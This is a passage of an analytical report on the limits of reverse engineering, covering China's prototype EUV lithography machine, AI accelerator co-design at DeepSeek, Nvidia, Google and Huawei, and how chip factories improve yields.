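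### Replies to the Gillis

Horowitz and Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2019), and the Gillis replied there. The Gillis had cited Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, among those who think hardware is easy to copy. His own theory, set out in a 2010 book, is that the spread of a military innovation depends mainly on how much it costs and how far armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Under this theory, a country could build a good copy and use it badly, or gain a great deal from a mediocre one.

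Mauro Gilli told Gady that the objection the Gillis met most often was that a government with enough political will finds a way. He replied that some production skills take a long time to learn, however badly a country wants them. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. Andrea Gilli said that the pushback had come mostly from political scientists, and that engineers and managers in the defence industry largely agreed with the article.

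Mauro Gilli accepted another objection, that a country unable to copy an expensive weapon may be able to defeat it with a cheap one, such as a missile aimed at an aircraft carrier. But he pointed out that China was still building its own carriers, fighters and submarines, which suggests that its leaders do not think missiles are enough.

According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a Soviet physicist explained in a journal in 1962 how to reduce radar reflections, and American professors have published on the subject since the 1980s. The United States was still unrivalled in stealth decades later, so other countries were not held back by a shortage of theory.

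Newer assessments do not settle whether the Gillis were right about China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), a report to Congress, described China as a successful "fast follower" that now leads in several military technologies. China has also fitted J-20s with improved domestic engines since 2021. But Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), an opinion article, estimated that the J-20 may be as visible to radar as the F/A-18 Super Hornet, which is not a stealth aircraft. In Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), a US Air Force researcher, Major Derek Ecklebe, said that Chinese assessments of American stealth are often technically inaccurate. He thinks they miss how far stealth depends on tactics, which nobody could learn from a wreck,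 as well as on the aircraft.

The Gillis claimed that a follower can no longer catch up for a fraction of the leader's cost and in a fraction of the time, not that imitation must fail. The J-20's twenty years fit that claim. The Commission's examples of Chinese leadership do not contradict it, since a country can take the lead in a technology without having copied it cheaply.

### The Chinese EUV prototype

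Chip lithography is a more direct test for AI computing. In an EUV machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma, which emits extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors collect the light, reflect it off a mask carrying the circuit pattern, and focus a smaller image of the pattern on the silicon wafer. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made this way in 2019. CSET describes the effort as a 30-year race.

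Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The government wanted working chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

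The laboratory used parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera filmed each desk to document the work, and those who reassembled a part received a bonus. The films are a form of codification because later recruits can learn from them, but they show how a part fits together, not how Zeiss or another supplier made it.

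Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans' close knowledge of the technology. In terms of the four gaps, the veterans closed those that the parts alone left open. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the veterans' contribution was skill and how much was confidential information they remembered. Even with their help, the team could not make its machine as small as ASML's, which is about the size of a school bus, and the result filled nearly a whole factory floor. The machine lagged behind ASML's mainly because the researchers could not obtain mirrors like those that the German optics company Zeiss makes for ASML.

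These details come from a few anonymous people, though Reuters confirmed several of them with more than one source. Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* described the machine as an assembly of disparate parts, unfit for any kind of manufacturing. That description is fair, but it would also have fit many first prototypes that later led to products.

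In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one of its EUV machines had reached China. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea. The machines weigh about 180 tonnes, travel in large cargo planes and need lengthy installation and servicing. ASML categorically denied having shipped any EUV system, or any component designed specifically for one, to China, and the US government has published no evidence. ASML's denial covers only its own shipments, so it is compatible with Reuters' account of parts that reached Shenzhen through second-hand markets.

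In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt prototype EUV light source. The company says 90 per cent of the components were made in China. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), the source is three to five years from mass production, and the main obstacles are power and long-term stability. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, which is about forty times the prototype's output.

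The light-sensitive coating on a wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so a source with a fortieth of the power takes forty times as long to deliver it. If exposure took all the time, a machine that printed 200 wafers an hour at 600 watts would print five an hour at 15 watts. ASML's early test machines had sources of about 10 watts around 2011, and the company reached 250 watts in 2017. Other Chinese groups may be further along. Tom's Hardware also reports that a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method.

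A light source is only one part of the machine, and a prototype may serve purposes other than making chips. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said China may be trying to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. He said China had earlier announced a less advanced lithography machine, but he had still not heard of anyone using it in mass production. He added that a South Korean company could truthfully say it had made an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial production.

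### What access to the machine can teach

The Gillis and two co-authors returned to the subject in July 2026 in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). They consider what China would gain if it had a complete EUV machine, large parts of one, or only components. They accept that it could learn faster how to make individual components and subsystems, and could see some of ASML's architectural choices. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times makes a similar but more hopeful argument, that reverse engineering is gradually helping Chinese researchers master the key components.

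Gilli and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in making the parts work together. The laser gives off heat, and the mask shakes its surroundings as it accelerates at a rate that would take a car from rest to 100 kilometres an hour in a fraction of a second. The machine must run for months without the heat or the shaking disturbing mirrors and sensors whose tolerances can be smaller than an atom. An EUV machine has about 700,000 parts, including those inside its subsystems. ASML and its suppliers work out the specification of each component together and revise it until the whole machine runs. A copier who measured every part would have the finished design but not the reasons for it, and would not know what to adjust when a substitute part behaved slightly differently.

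The materials present the same difficulty. A chipmaker needs a photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, that suits the machine's exact dose and wavelength and does not give off gases that dirty the mirrors. A few companies, mainly Japanese, supply most of it. Tokyo Electron makes essentially all the equipment that applies and develops the coating for EUV, and two or three firms make the blank masks. Suppliers have tuned all these products to ASML's machine over years, so a Chinese copy would need either the same products or a complete matching set of its own.

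Someone also has to keep the machine running. ASML has roughly 10,000 customer-support engineers working twelve-hour shifts, day and night, in its customers' factories. One of them noticed a slight distortion in a cooling hose by touch, before it burst and stopped the machine. Collins called this kind of tacit knowledge somatic, and a camera over a workbench would not have recorded it.

The same article also contains evidence for the other side. ASML trains support engineers for close to a year before letting them work on a machine unsupervised. A skill that a newcomer can learn in a year is a modest barrier for anyone who can hire a few of its teachers. The article's larger claim is that no individual knows enough to reproduce the system, and the Shenzhen laboratory has partly addressed this by recruiting a group.

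The best case against the Gillis begins with their standard of success, competitive performance at scale. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines, so even a slow and unreliable one could be worth having. The state can also guarantee buyers for Chinese equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, new Chinese chip factories have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers since the end of 2025. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a usable Chinese light source was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline", since commercial EUV already exists.

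Copying can also give engineers some of the experience that the Gillis think it cannot. Tupolev's suppliers learned to make new materials because Stalin had ordered them to reproduce a foreign aircraft, and a graduate who spends two years failing to reassemble an ASML component is getting practice too. Gilli and colleagues suggest that Western governments should encourage Chinese engineers to waste their time on technologies they cannot reproduce, but that policy could help China if copying is a form of training.

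Older lithography machines offer the best available evidence on this dispute. Chinese factories have owned ASML's immersion DUV machines and their manuals for many years, and still use the machines to make China's most advanced chips. Chinese engineers have therefore had the access to DUV that U.S. officials fear they may now have to EUV. Yet China planned to build only about five immersion machines in 2026, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML supplies in a typical year, and Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components of the Chinese machines still come from Japan. In 2025, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, began testing a Chinese machine that resembles a model ASML introduced in 2008.

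This strongly supports the Gillis' argument about time, but the delay overstates the technical difficulty. For most of those years Chinese factories could buy from ASML, so they had little reason to use a worse domestic machine while its makers learned. Export controls have since made the most advanced DUV machines harder to get, though Chinese factories can still buy some ASML equipment. The five machines are going to factories for testing, and the results will show whether Chinese engineers learn faster now that they have customers.

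Gilli and colleagues think China's most rational bet is to stop copying and invest in a technology in which ASML has no head start. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on one candidate, which would produce EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of tin droplets. It would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around and remains an academic project, according to Tom's Hardware. The ring would replace only the light source, so its builders would still need mirrors, masks and photoresists to go with it.

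## How co-design works inside an AI accelerator system

A rival that can make or buy accelerators still has to get useful work out of them. Manufacturers advertise a chip's peak speed, the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy, but large training runs usually reach less than half of that. Much of co-design aims to narrow this gap.

### Peak speed and delivered speed

Engineers measure accelerators in floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, per second. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second, and one PFLOP/s is a thousand TFLOP/s. An accelerator can calculate only with numbers that have arrived from memory, so either its arithmetic units or its memory sets the speed, whichever is slower. Computer architects call this the roofline rule:

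attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A program's "operations per byte" is the number of arithmetic operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator of 2023, has a peak of roughly 1,000 TFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of roughly 3 terabytes (TB) a second.

| Operations per byte | Speed the memory can support | Speed the chip reaches |
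|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 TFLOP/s | 3 TFLOP/s |
| 100 | 300 TFLOP/s | 300 TFLOP/s |
| 250 | 750 TFLOP/s | 750 TFLOP/s |
| 333 | 1,000 TFLOP/s | 1,000 TFLOP/s |
| 500 | 1,500 TFLOP/s | 1,000 TFLOP/s |

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and requires moving about 3n² numbers, two matrices in and one out. At two bytes per number, that is n/3 operations per byte moved, or 100 for matrices with 300 rows and 250 for matrices with 750 rows.

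This works only if the kernel keeps the numbers in the chip's cache, a small, fast memory on the processor, until it has finished with them. Large matrices do not fit, so the programmer cuts them into tiles. A kernel with badly chosen tiles may fetch everything twice, which halves the operations per byte and cuts the speed from 750 TFLOP/s to 375. The chip's designers affect the result by setting the cache size, and the model's designers by setting the size and shape of the matrices. Storing each number in one byte instead of two doubles the operations per byte, and on chips with 8-bit arithmetic units it also doubles the peak speed.

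The example chip runs at 0.3 per cent of its peak speed when it multiplies an n-by-n matrix by a single column of numbers. The multiplication takes 2n² operations on about n² two-byte numbers, so the chip does only one operation for each byte it reads. A language model does many of these multiplications when it writes an answer one token (a fragment of text) at a time.

Reaching a GPU's peak speed has become harder with each generation. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, but memory bandwidth only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, the number of operations per byte a program needs to reach peak speed doubles about every two and a half years. A kernel that kept one generation of GPUs busy may leave much of a later one idle, so kernel writers have to update their skills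 as the hardware changes.

Delivered speed also determines how many chips a developer needs. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), would take 18,478 H100s for 60 days. Meta reported using more than 16,000. The estimate implies that each chip sustains about 40 per cent of its peak speed. On the same assumption, the job would take 23,438 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. If Huawei's customers could sustain only 20 per cent, they would need nearly 47,000.

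### DeepSeek-V3: fitting a model to its chips

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of co-design from the model's side. It explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek changed DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, to suit the 2,048 Nvidia H800s used to train it. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules, with the links between chips cut from 900 gigabytes (GB) a second to 400.

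For attention, the hardware limit was memory. As a model writes, its attention layers look back at every earlier token, so the accelerator stores a set of numbers for each one in a "key-value cache" to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention" stores a compressed version of these numbers, which the model learns to produce during training. The cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1. A conversation of 128,000 tokens would fill 9 GB with DeepSeek's method and 66 GB with Llama's, and an H800 accelerator has 80 GB. DeepSeek's figure can be checked from the dimensions of the published model: 61 layers, 576 numbers per layer and two bytes per number make 70,272 bytes. Zhao and colleagues give no separate figure for the compression's effect, if any, on the quality of answers.

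**Mixture of experts.** With only 2,048 GPUs, DeepSeek was also short of arithmetic capacity. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of its 256 experts for each token, plus one that all tokens share, so only 37 billion parameters are active for each token. Training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1. These figures count operations, not training time, and the design shifts some of the burden to the network.

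Zhao and colleagues calculated how much that burden limits the speed at which the model answers users. If each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, exchanging the data for one layer takes about 121 microseconds over a link of 50 GB a second. The GPUs alternate between two batches, calculating for one while communicating for the other, so each layer takes 242 microseconds and all 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. That limits each user to 67 tokens a second, however fast the chips are. At the 900 GB a second of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical best cases.

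Eight-bit numbers take half the memory of 16-bit ones but are less precise, and the H800 GPU adds further error by rounding its running totals when it sums 8-bit products. To limit these errors, DeepSeek's engineers gave each small group of numbers its own scale factor and kept the totals in a more precise format. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, accuracy fell by less than 0.25 per cent compared with 16-bit training. Using 8-bit numbers also halved the data that GPUs send when they pass tokens to experts. Zhao and colleagues report no figure for the training time saved.

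DeepSeek describes abandoning a format that stored numbers on a logarithmic scale. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats. But the H800 has no circuits for converting to and from it, and converting during communication could add 50 to 100 per cent in overhead.

DeepSeek's GPUs sat in servers of eight. In practice, two GPUs could exchange about 160 GB a second within a server, but only about 40 GB a second between servers. DeepSeek therefore trained the model to choose each token's experts from at most four servers out of eight. Each chosen server received the token once and passed it on over its fast internal links, which halved the worst-case traffic on the slow links between servers. This routing required up to 20 of the processor blocks on each GPU to handle messages instead of doing arithmetic.

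DeepSeek also divided the network between servers into eight separate planes, one for each GPU in a server. This layout can connect 16,384 GPUs with two layers of switches at an estimated $4,390 per GPU, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. Training processed about 273 billion tokens a day on both this layout and a single-plane one. But regulatory constraints limited DeepSeek to just over 2,000 GPUs, and at that size an ordinary two-layer network costs the same per GPU, so the savings would have come mostly from expanding the cluster.

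After all of this, each GPU sustained 432 TFLOP/s, or 44 per cent of its 16-bit peak. That percentage overstates how fully the chip was used, because much of the arithmetic was in 8 bits, for which the chip's peak is twice as high.

### Nvidia's rack and Google's TPUs

DeepSeek had to accept the chips it could buy. Nvidia designs the chips, but must do so years before it knows which models will run on them. Its Rubin GPU can do 35 PFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, 3.5 times as much as the previous generation, Blackwell. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, attributes the increase to 40 per cent more processor blocks, arithmetic units twice as wide and a clock 25 per cent faster. Nvidia widened the units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, and 16-bit speed rose only 1.6-fold. Nvidia is evidently betting that developers will move most of their work to low precision,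 as DeepSeek had begun to do.

Nvidia's earlier bet of this kind, structured sparsity, failed. It let several generations of GPUs run twice as fast if two of every four numbers were zero, but forcing half the numbers to zero made models less accurate, so programmers mostly ignored the feature. Rubin instead detects zeros that occur naturally and skips them. Nvidia advertises 50 PFLOP/s on that basis, but Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the new method will work well.

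Memory bandwidth shows how Nvidia's plans depend on its suppliers. The company first announced 13 TB/s for Rubin and later raised this to 22 TB/s. On the same processor, a kernel that does 1,000 operations per byte would reach 13 PFLOP/s with the first figure and 22 PFLOP/s with the second. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia wanted to match a coming AMD accelerator and asked HBM makers for speeds well above the industry standard. In February 2026 the suppliers were struggling to reach those speeds, and the analysts expected the first shipments to run at closer to 20 TB/s.

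A sound roofline calculation can still lead to the wrong product. It shows that arithmetic limits how fast a model reads a prompt, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes the answer. Nvidia therefore planned a cheaper chip just for reading prompts, with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. A sharp rise in the price of ordinary memory then removed much of the saving, and Nvidia began to explore versions with HBM.

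At the rack level, Nvidia drew on its experience with the previous generation, removing the cables from the Rubin trays because they had been the main point of failure in assembling Blackwell racks. The links between the 72 GPUs carry 260 TB a second in total, which Nvidia presents as the answer to the traffic that mixture-of-experts models create. Its evidence is a CoreWeave test using DeepSeek-R1, which shares V3's architecture. In that test, a Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack. This gain is larger than the improvement in arithmetic, memory or links alone, so some of it probably comes from how they fit together. But the Rubin rack also has newer chips from a denser process, and CoreWeave is a close partner of Nvidia, so the test cannot show how much of the gain comes from that fit.

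Google has an advantage over Nvidia because it also develops leading AI models. In April 2026 it split its TPU into two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for answering users. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* credits the design to a partnership with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) cites the shift from dense models to mixtures of experts as one reason new hardware needs more than extra arithmetic capacity.

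The 8i's design follows that reasoning. It has twice the link bandwidth of its predecessor, a network whose longest route between two chips is less than half as long, and a dedicated unit for operations in which many chips combine their results. Google Cloud claims 80 per cent more performance per dollar, but this is the company's own comparison with its older product. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* notes that the raw specifications still trail those of Nvidia and AMD.

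Google now designs more of the system itself. It pairs every two 8i chips with one of its own Axion processors, according to ServeTheHome, instead of the standard processors it used to buy. It still relies on outside firms for chip design work. Broadcom was its only partner for this from 2015 until MediaTek joined for the eighth generation. In November Google added two more versions, bringing the total to four new TPU systems in one year, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026).

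Google publishes a lot about its TPUs, but late. In 2021, it published a journal article on how it had designed its 2017 and 2018 chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) appeared two months after Google announced Ironwood's successors. A rival relying on these papers would learn about the previous generation.

### Huawei's larger system

Huawei cannot have its chips made on the most advanced processes. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, told reporters in September 2026 that domestic manufacturing limits its individual chips and that Huawei compensates by linking many of them into one computer, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language report *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026).

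*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large product of this approach. The system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Xu and colleagues give each Ascend a 16-bit peak of about 0.78 PFLOP/s. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for the system, gives each chip 3.2 TB a second of memory bandwidth. The system's peak is about 300 PFLOP/s, compared with 162 PFLOP/s for 72 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by using more than five times as many to reach less than twice the peak, but Xu Zhijun has said that the company cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

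Such a machine is useful only if distant chips can exchange data almost as fast as neighbouring ones. Most suppliers use one kind of network inside the rack and another outside it. Xu Zhijun said that a GPU in Nvidia's latest rack could exchange 1.8 TB a second with others in the rack, but only 0.2 TB a second outside it. Huawei uses a single protocol, UnifiedBus, for both, and he put its speed between racks at up to 0.8 TB a second. According to *UB-Mesh* (2025), a paper on a related Huawei network, using one protocol removes the conversions between networks and simplifies drivers and communication libraries. Zuo and colleagues measured less than 3 per cent bandwidth loss between servers.

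UnifiedBus also lets a processor read another machine's memory with an ordinary load instruction, without first preparing a message. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, claims in *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026) that this cut round-trip time from tens of microseconds to about a hundred nanoseconds. However, he compares it with the ordinary internet protocol, which AI clusters already avoid. Bojie Li, an outside engineer, made a fairer comparison in *OpenURMA* (2026) by simulating UnifiedBus and a common data-centre protocol. Fetching 64 bytes took about 500 nanoseconds with UnifiedBus and 2,186 with the other protocol, but for blocks of 16 to 64 kilobytes the two were within about 5 per cent of each other. AI training mostly moves large blocks, so Huawei's bandwidth between racks probably matters more than its short delays.

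Huawei is replacing most of the copper wiring with optical links. It puts the unit that converts electrical signals to light about five centimetres from the chip, while some rivals plan to put it inside the chip's package. Xu Zhijun said this cut the cost by nearly 40 per cent, and a faulty optical unit no longer ruins an expensive accelerator. Liao said the circuit was simple but had been very hard to mass-produce, because small changes in temperature alter how the parts handle light.

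His paper explains why Huawei took the less ambitious option. A project that takes on twenty hard physical problems, with a 90 per cent chance of solving each, has about a 12 per cent chance of solving them all. With five such problems, the chance is 59 per cent.

### What a team could repeat from the publications

A competent team with comparable chips and every document mentioned so far could repeat some of these decisions directly, but for others it would need something nobody has published.

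| Decision | What a team would need to repeat it | Firmness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's compressed attention and mixture of experts | The publication | Firm: another company has run them on different chips |
| DeepSeek's 8-bit training | The publication, and some trial and error | Moderate: DeepSeek reports accuracy only for smaller test models |
| The UnifiedBus protocol | The published specification, and tuning | Moderate: an outsider rebuilt part of it, in simulation |
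| Rubin's emphasis on 4-bit and 8-bit units | A forecast of future models | Moderate: analysts inferred the reason from the design |
| Rubin's faster memory | Close contact with suppliers | Moderate: it rests on one firm's industry sources |
| Google's separate TPUs for training and answering | A forecast, with help from a model developer | Weak: Google states the partnership but gives no detail |
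| Huawei's optical module | Lessons from unpublished failures | Weak: only Huawei's own executives have described them |

The best evidence that others can repeat DeepSeek's choices comes from Huawei. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on Ascend chips and wrote their own kernels for its compressed attention. They used 8-bit integers because the chip has no 8-bit floating-point units. They also gave each of the model's experts its own die, whereas DeepSeek put several on each GPU. They clearly understood the design well enough to change it. However, running a finished model is easier than training one, and Huawei has far more engineers than most rivals could assemble.

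Readers of the DeepSeek paper learn less about how to find the next design. DeepSeek's researchers tested each technique on small models, adjusted it briefly at larger scale and then put everything into a single full training run, because testing every combination at full size would have cost too much. Deciding which small-model results to trust at large scale takes the kind of judgement that weapons designers described to MacKenzie and Spinardi. The paper reports one abandoned idea in detail, and outsiders cannot tell how many others there were. The assignment to unpublished failures is therefore the least certain in the table. Such failures are also easy to pass on, as DeepSeek showed with its logarithmic format.

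Li's work shows more exactly what a specification leaves out. He built two layers of UnifiedBus from Huawei's public documents alone, writing all the code with AI tools. The specification describes how the network should respond to congestion but lets each manufacturer decide how full a queue must be before the response begins. He chose settings that matched results published elsewhere, and his simulated links ran at 96 per cent of capacity. Moving one setting from 97 to 90 per cent lowered that figure by about five percentage points. One person with a simulator could therefore find the missing values. But he has not run the design on a physical chip, and he declined to compare it with Nvidia's network hardware, which has been optimised over many product cycles.

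Forecasts are harder to classify because a good one can be luck. Zuo and colleagues write that the emergence of large mixture-of-experts models validated Huawei's "architectural foresight", but also that the initial design came before such models were common. Huawei had bet on fast communication in general, and that suited these models. Its current forecasts rest on closer contact with developers. Huxiu quotes Liao as expecting six or seven leading Chinese laboratories to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, and he said Huawei had sized its clusters of 200,000 or more chips to match. A follower that waits to see which kind of model succeeds is likely to stay a generation behind, as the Soviet copiers of IBM's computers did.

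A company's influence over its suppliers often depends on how much it buys rather than what it knows. Any engineer who knows the roofline rule can see that Rubin needed faster memory. Nvidia could ask for a speed outside the standard because it buys HBM in enormous quantities, which gave memory makers good reason to attempt it. In terms of the four gaps, a rival without that influence lacks money and capacity, so better documents or experts would not get it faster memory.

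## Manufacturing know-how: yield, memory, packaging and transferred factories

Nvidia and Huawei both depend on other companies to make the accelerators they design. A manufacturer starts with the design files, a recipe and a factory full of machines, and much of its early output is scrap. Observers often cite the learning that follows as the clearest case of tacit knowledge in the chip industry. There is good evidence that this learning matters, but people also blame missing know-how for factories that failed for other reasons.

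### How a factory learns

Factories make chips on wafers, silicon discs 30 centimetres across that hold dozens or hundreds of chips each. Machines lay down a film, print a pattern on it, etch the pattern, polish and clean the surface, and repeat, for hundreds of steps in all. If a process had 500 steps and each left 99.9 per cent of the chips unharmed, only 61 per cent would survive to the end. At 99.99 per cent per step, 95 per cent would. The steps also interact. A film that is slightly too thick changes how long the next etch should last, and the fault may not show until electrical tests on the finished wafer, about three months later on an advanced process.

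Engineers trace faults back to their causes, starting with a map of the failed chips on each wafer. A ring of failures near the edge suggests uneven etching, and a failure at the same spot in every exposure suggests a flaw in the mask. They cut into the suspect spot and look at it under an electron microscope. Then they process some wafers with the old recipe and some with a changed one, and compare the results. To avoid waiting months for an answer, they also send test wafers through only a few steps.

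Some faults have nothing to do with the process recipe. Vincent DeGiorgio, who has worked on risk in chip factories for four decades, told TechSoda that contamination is the most frequent operational failure. If a gas supplier has a problem at its own plant and does not warn the factory at once, the contamination goes straight into the wafers. DeGiorgio is also codifying some of the industry's "tribal knowledge". More than 100 contributors sent him 1,600 pages, which he has cut to an 800-page handbook on safety, property and interruptions to production. Factories have little reason to hide this information from one another, but they keep their process recipes secret.

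Access to the best machines does not guarantee a good yield. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reports that Samsung's first 3-nanometre process yielded 10 to 20 per cent after mass production began in 2022, while TSMC's began a few months later at 60 to 80 per cent. Both companies could buy EUV machines, and neither was short of money. But Samsung had switched to a new type of transistor while TSMC kept the older type, so some of the difference is due to Samsung's harder task.

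### The arithmetic of defects

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on a wafer at random, like the first drops of rain on a pavement, and that one defect ruins a chip. The share of chips with no defect is then

Y = exp(−A·D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Statisticians call this the Poisson model.

| Chip area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² |
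|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 90% | 74% |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 30% |
| 8 cm² | 45% | 9% |

A wafer has room for about 64 chips of 8 cm², roughly the largest size that lithography machines can print. About 29 of them work at 0.1 defects per cm², and about six at 0.3. A factory with the higher defect rate therefore gets about a fifth as many good chips from the same wafers, machines and electricity. For chips of 1 cm² it gets only 18 per cent fewer, so a factory can make phone chips quite profitably and still struggle with accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 1.37 cm². If its yield were 70 per cent, chips of 8 cm² made with the same defect density would have a yield of only 12 per cent.

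Real defects tend to cluster, so several often fall on one chip while its neighbours have none. The Poisson model therefore overstates the losses on large chips. A common correction is Y = (1 + A·D/α)^−α, where a smaller α means more clustering. With α at 3, the two yields for an 8 cm² chip become 49 and 17 per cent, and the ratio between them falls from five to about three.

Designers can do more by making chips that tolerate defects. An accelerator consists mostly of identical processor blocks, so its maker can switch off a faulty block and sell the rest. Nvidia's H100 has 144 such blocks and ships with 132 of them switched on. Suppose that blocks take up 80 per cent of an 8 cm² chip and that the maker can sell any chip with at most two defects in the blocks and none elsewhere. Under the Poisson model, the saleable share is

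exp(−A·D) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = 0.8·A·D

This gives yields of 83 per cent at 0.1 defects per cm² and 43 per cent at 0.3. The worse factory now gets about half as many saleable chips as the better one, instead of a fifth. The chip is slower, because its specification has to allow for the missing blocks.

### SMIC's yields

SMIC makes China's most advanced logic chips but does not publish their yields, so the available figures come from analysts and unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of a roughly 20 per cent yield for the largest dies that SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon on SMIC's 7-nanometre process, N+2. Morgan Stanley expected a 30 per cent yield for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, but that figure comes from a snippet posted on social media. It is unclear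 whether either figure counts partly disabled chips as good.

A yield of 20 per cent on an 8 cm² chip implies 0.2 defects per cm². By 2020, TSMC had reduced defects in its 7-nanometre process to about 0.09 per cm², which would give a yield of 49 per cent on a chip of the same size. The lack of EUV machines cannot by itself explain SMIC's shortfall at this node, because TSMC had reached mass production at 7 nanometres without them by 2018, as CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* points out.

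CSIS, a Washington think tank, offers better evidence that know-how was the constraint. SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips, on sale by July 2022 at the latest, were simple ones for mining cryptocurrency. CSIS judged that SMIC couldn't make more complex chips in 2021 because it lacked skill and experience with the equipment it already had, not necessarily because it needed more. By 2023 SMIC was making a full phone processor for Huawei, so practice had closed much of the gap. But SMIC also had significant technical advice from foreigners, some of which may have conveyed secrets. Americans were among the advisers until the United States forbade this in October 2022. The same rules restricted spare parts, software updates and maintenance, so a shortage of equipment and service probably accounts for part of SMIC's low yield since then.

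SMIC's newest process, N+3, is often described as 5-nanometre class but is less dense than that label suggests. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 and found that it matched the density of N6, TSMC's refined 7-nanometre process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* likewise found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC reaches this density with repeated DUV passes, which have to line up extremely precisely. Each pass adds a chance of misalignment and defects, and according to Tom's Hardware the yield of the wiring layers can collapse abruptly once the errors exceed what the design allows. SMIC's lack of EUV machines therefore matters much more for N+3 than it did at 7 nanometres.

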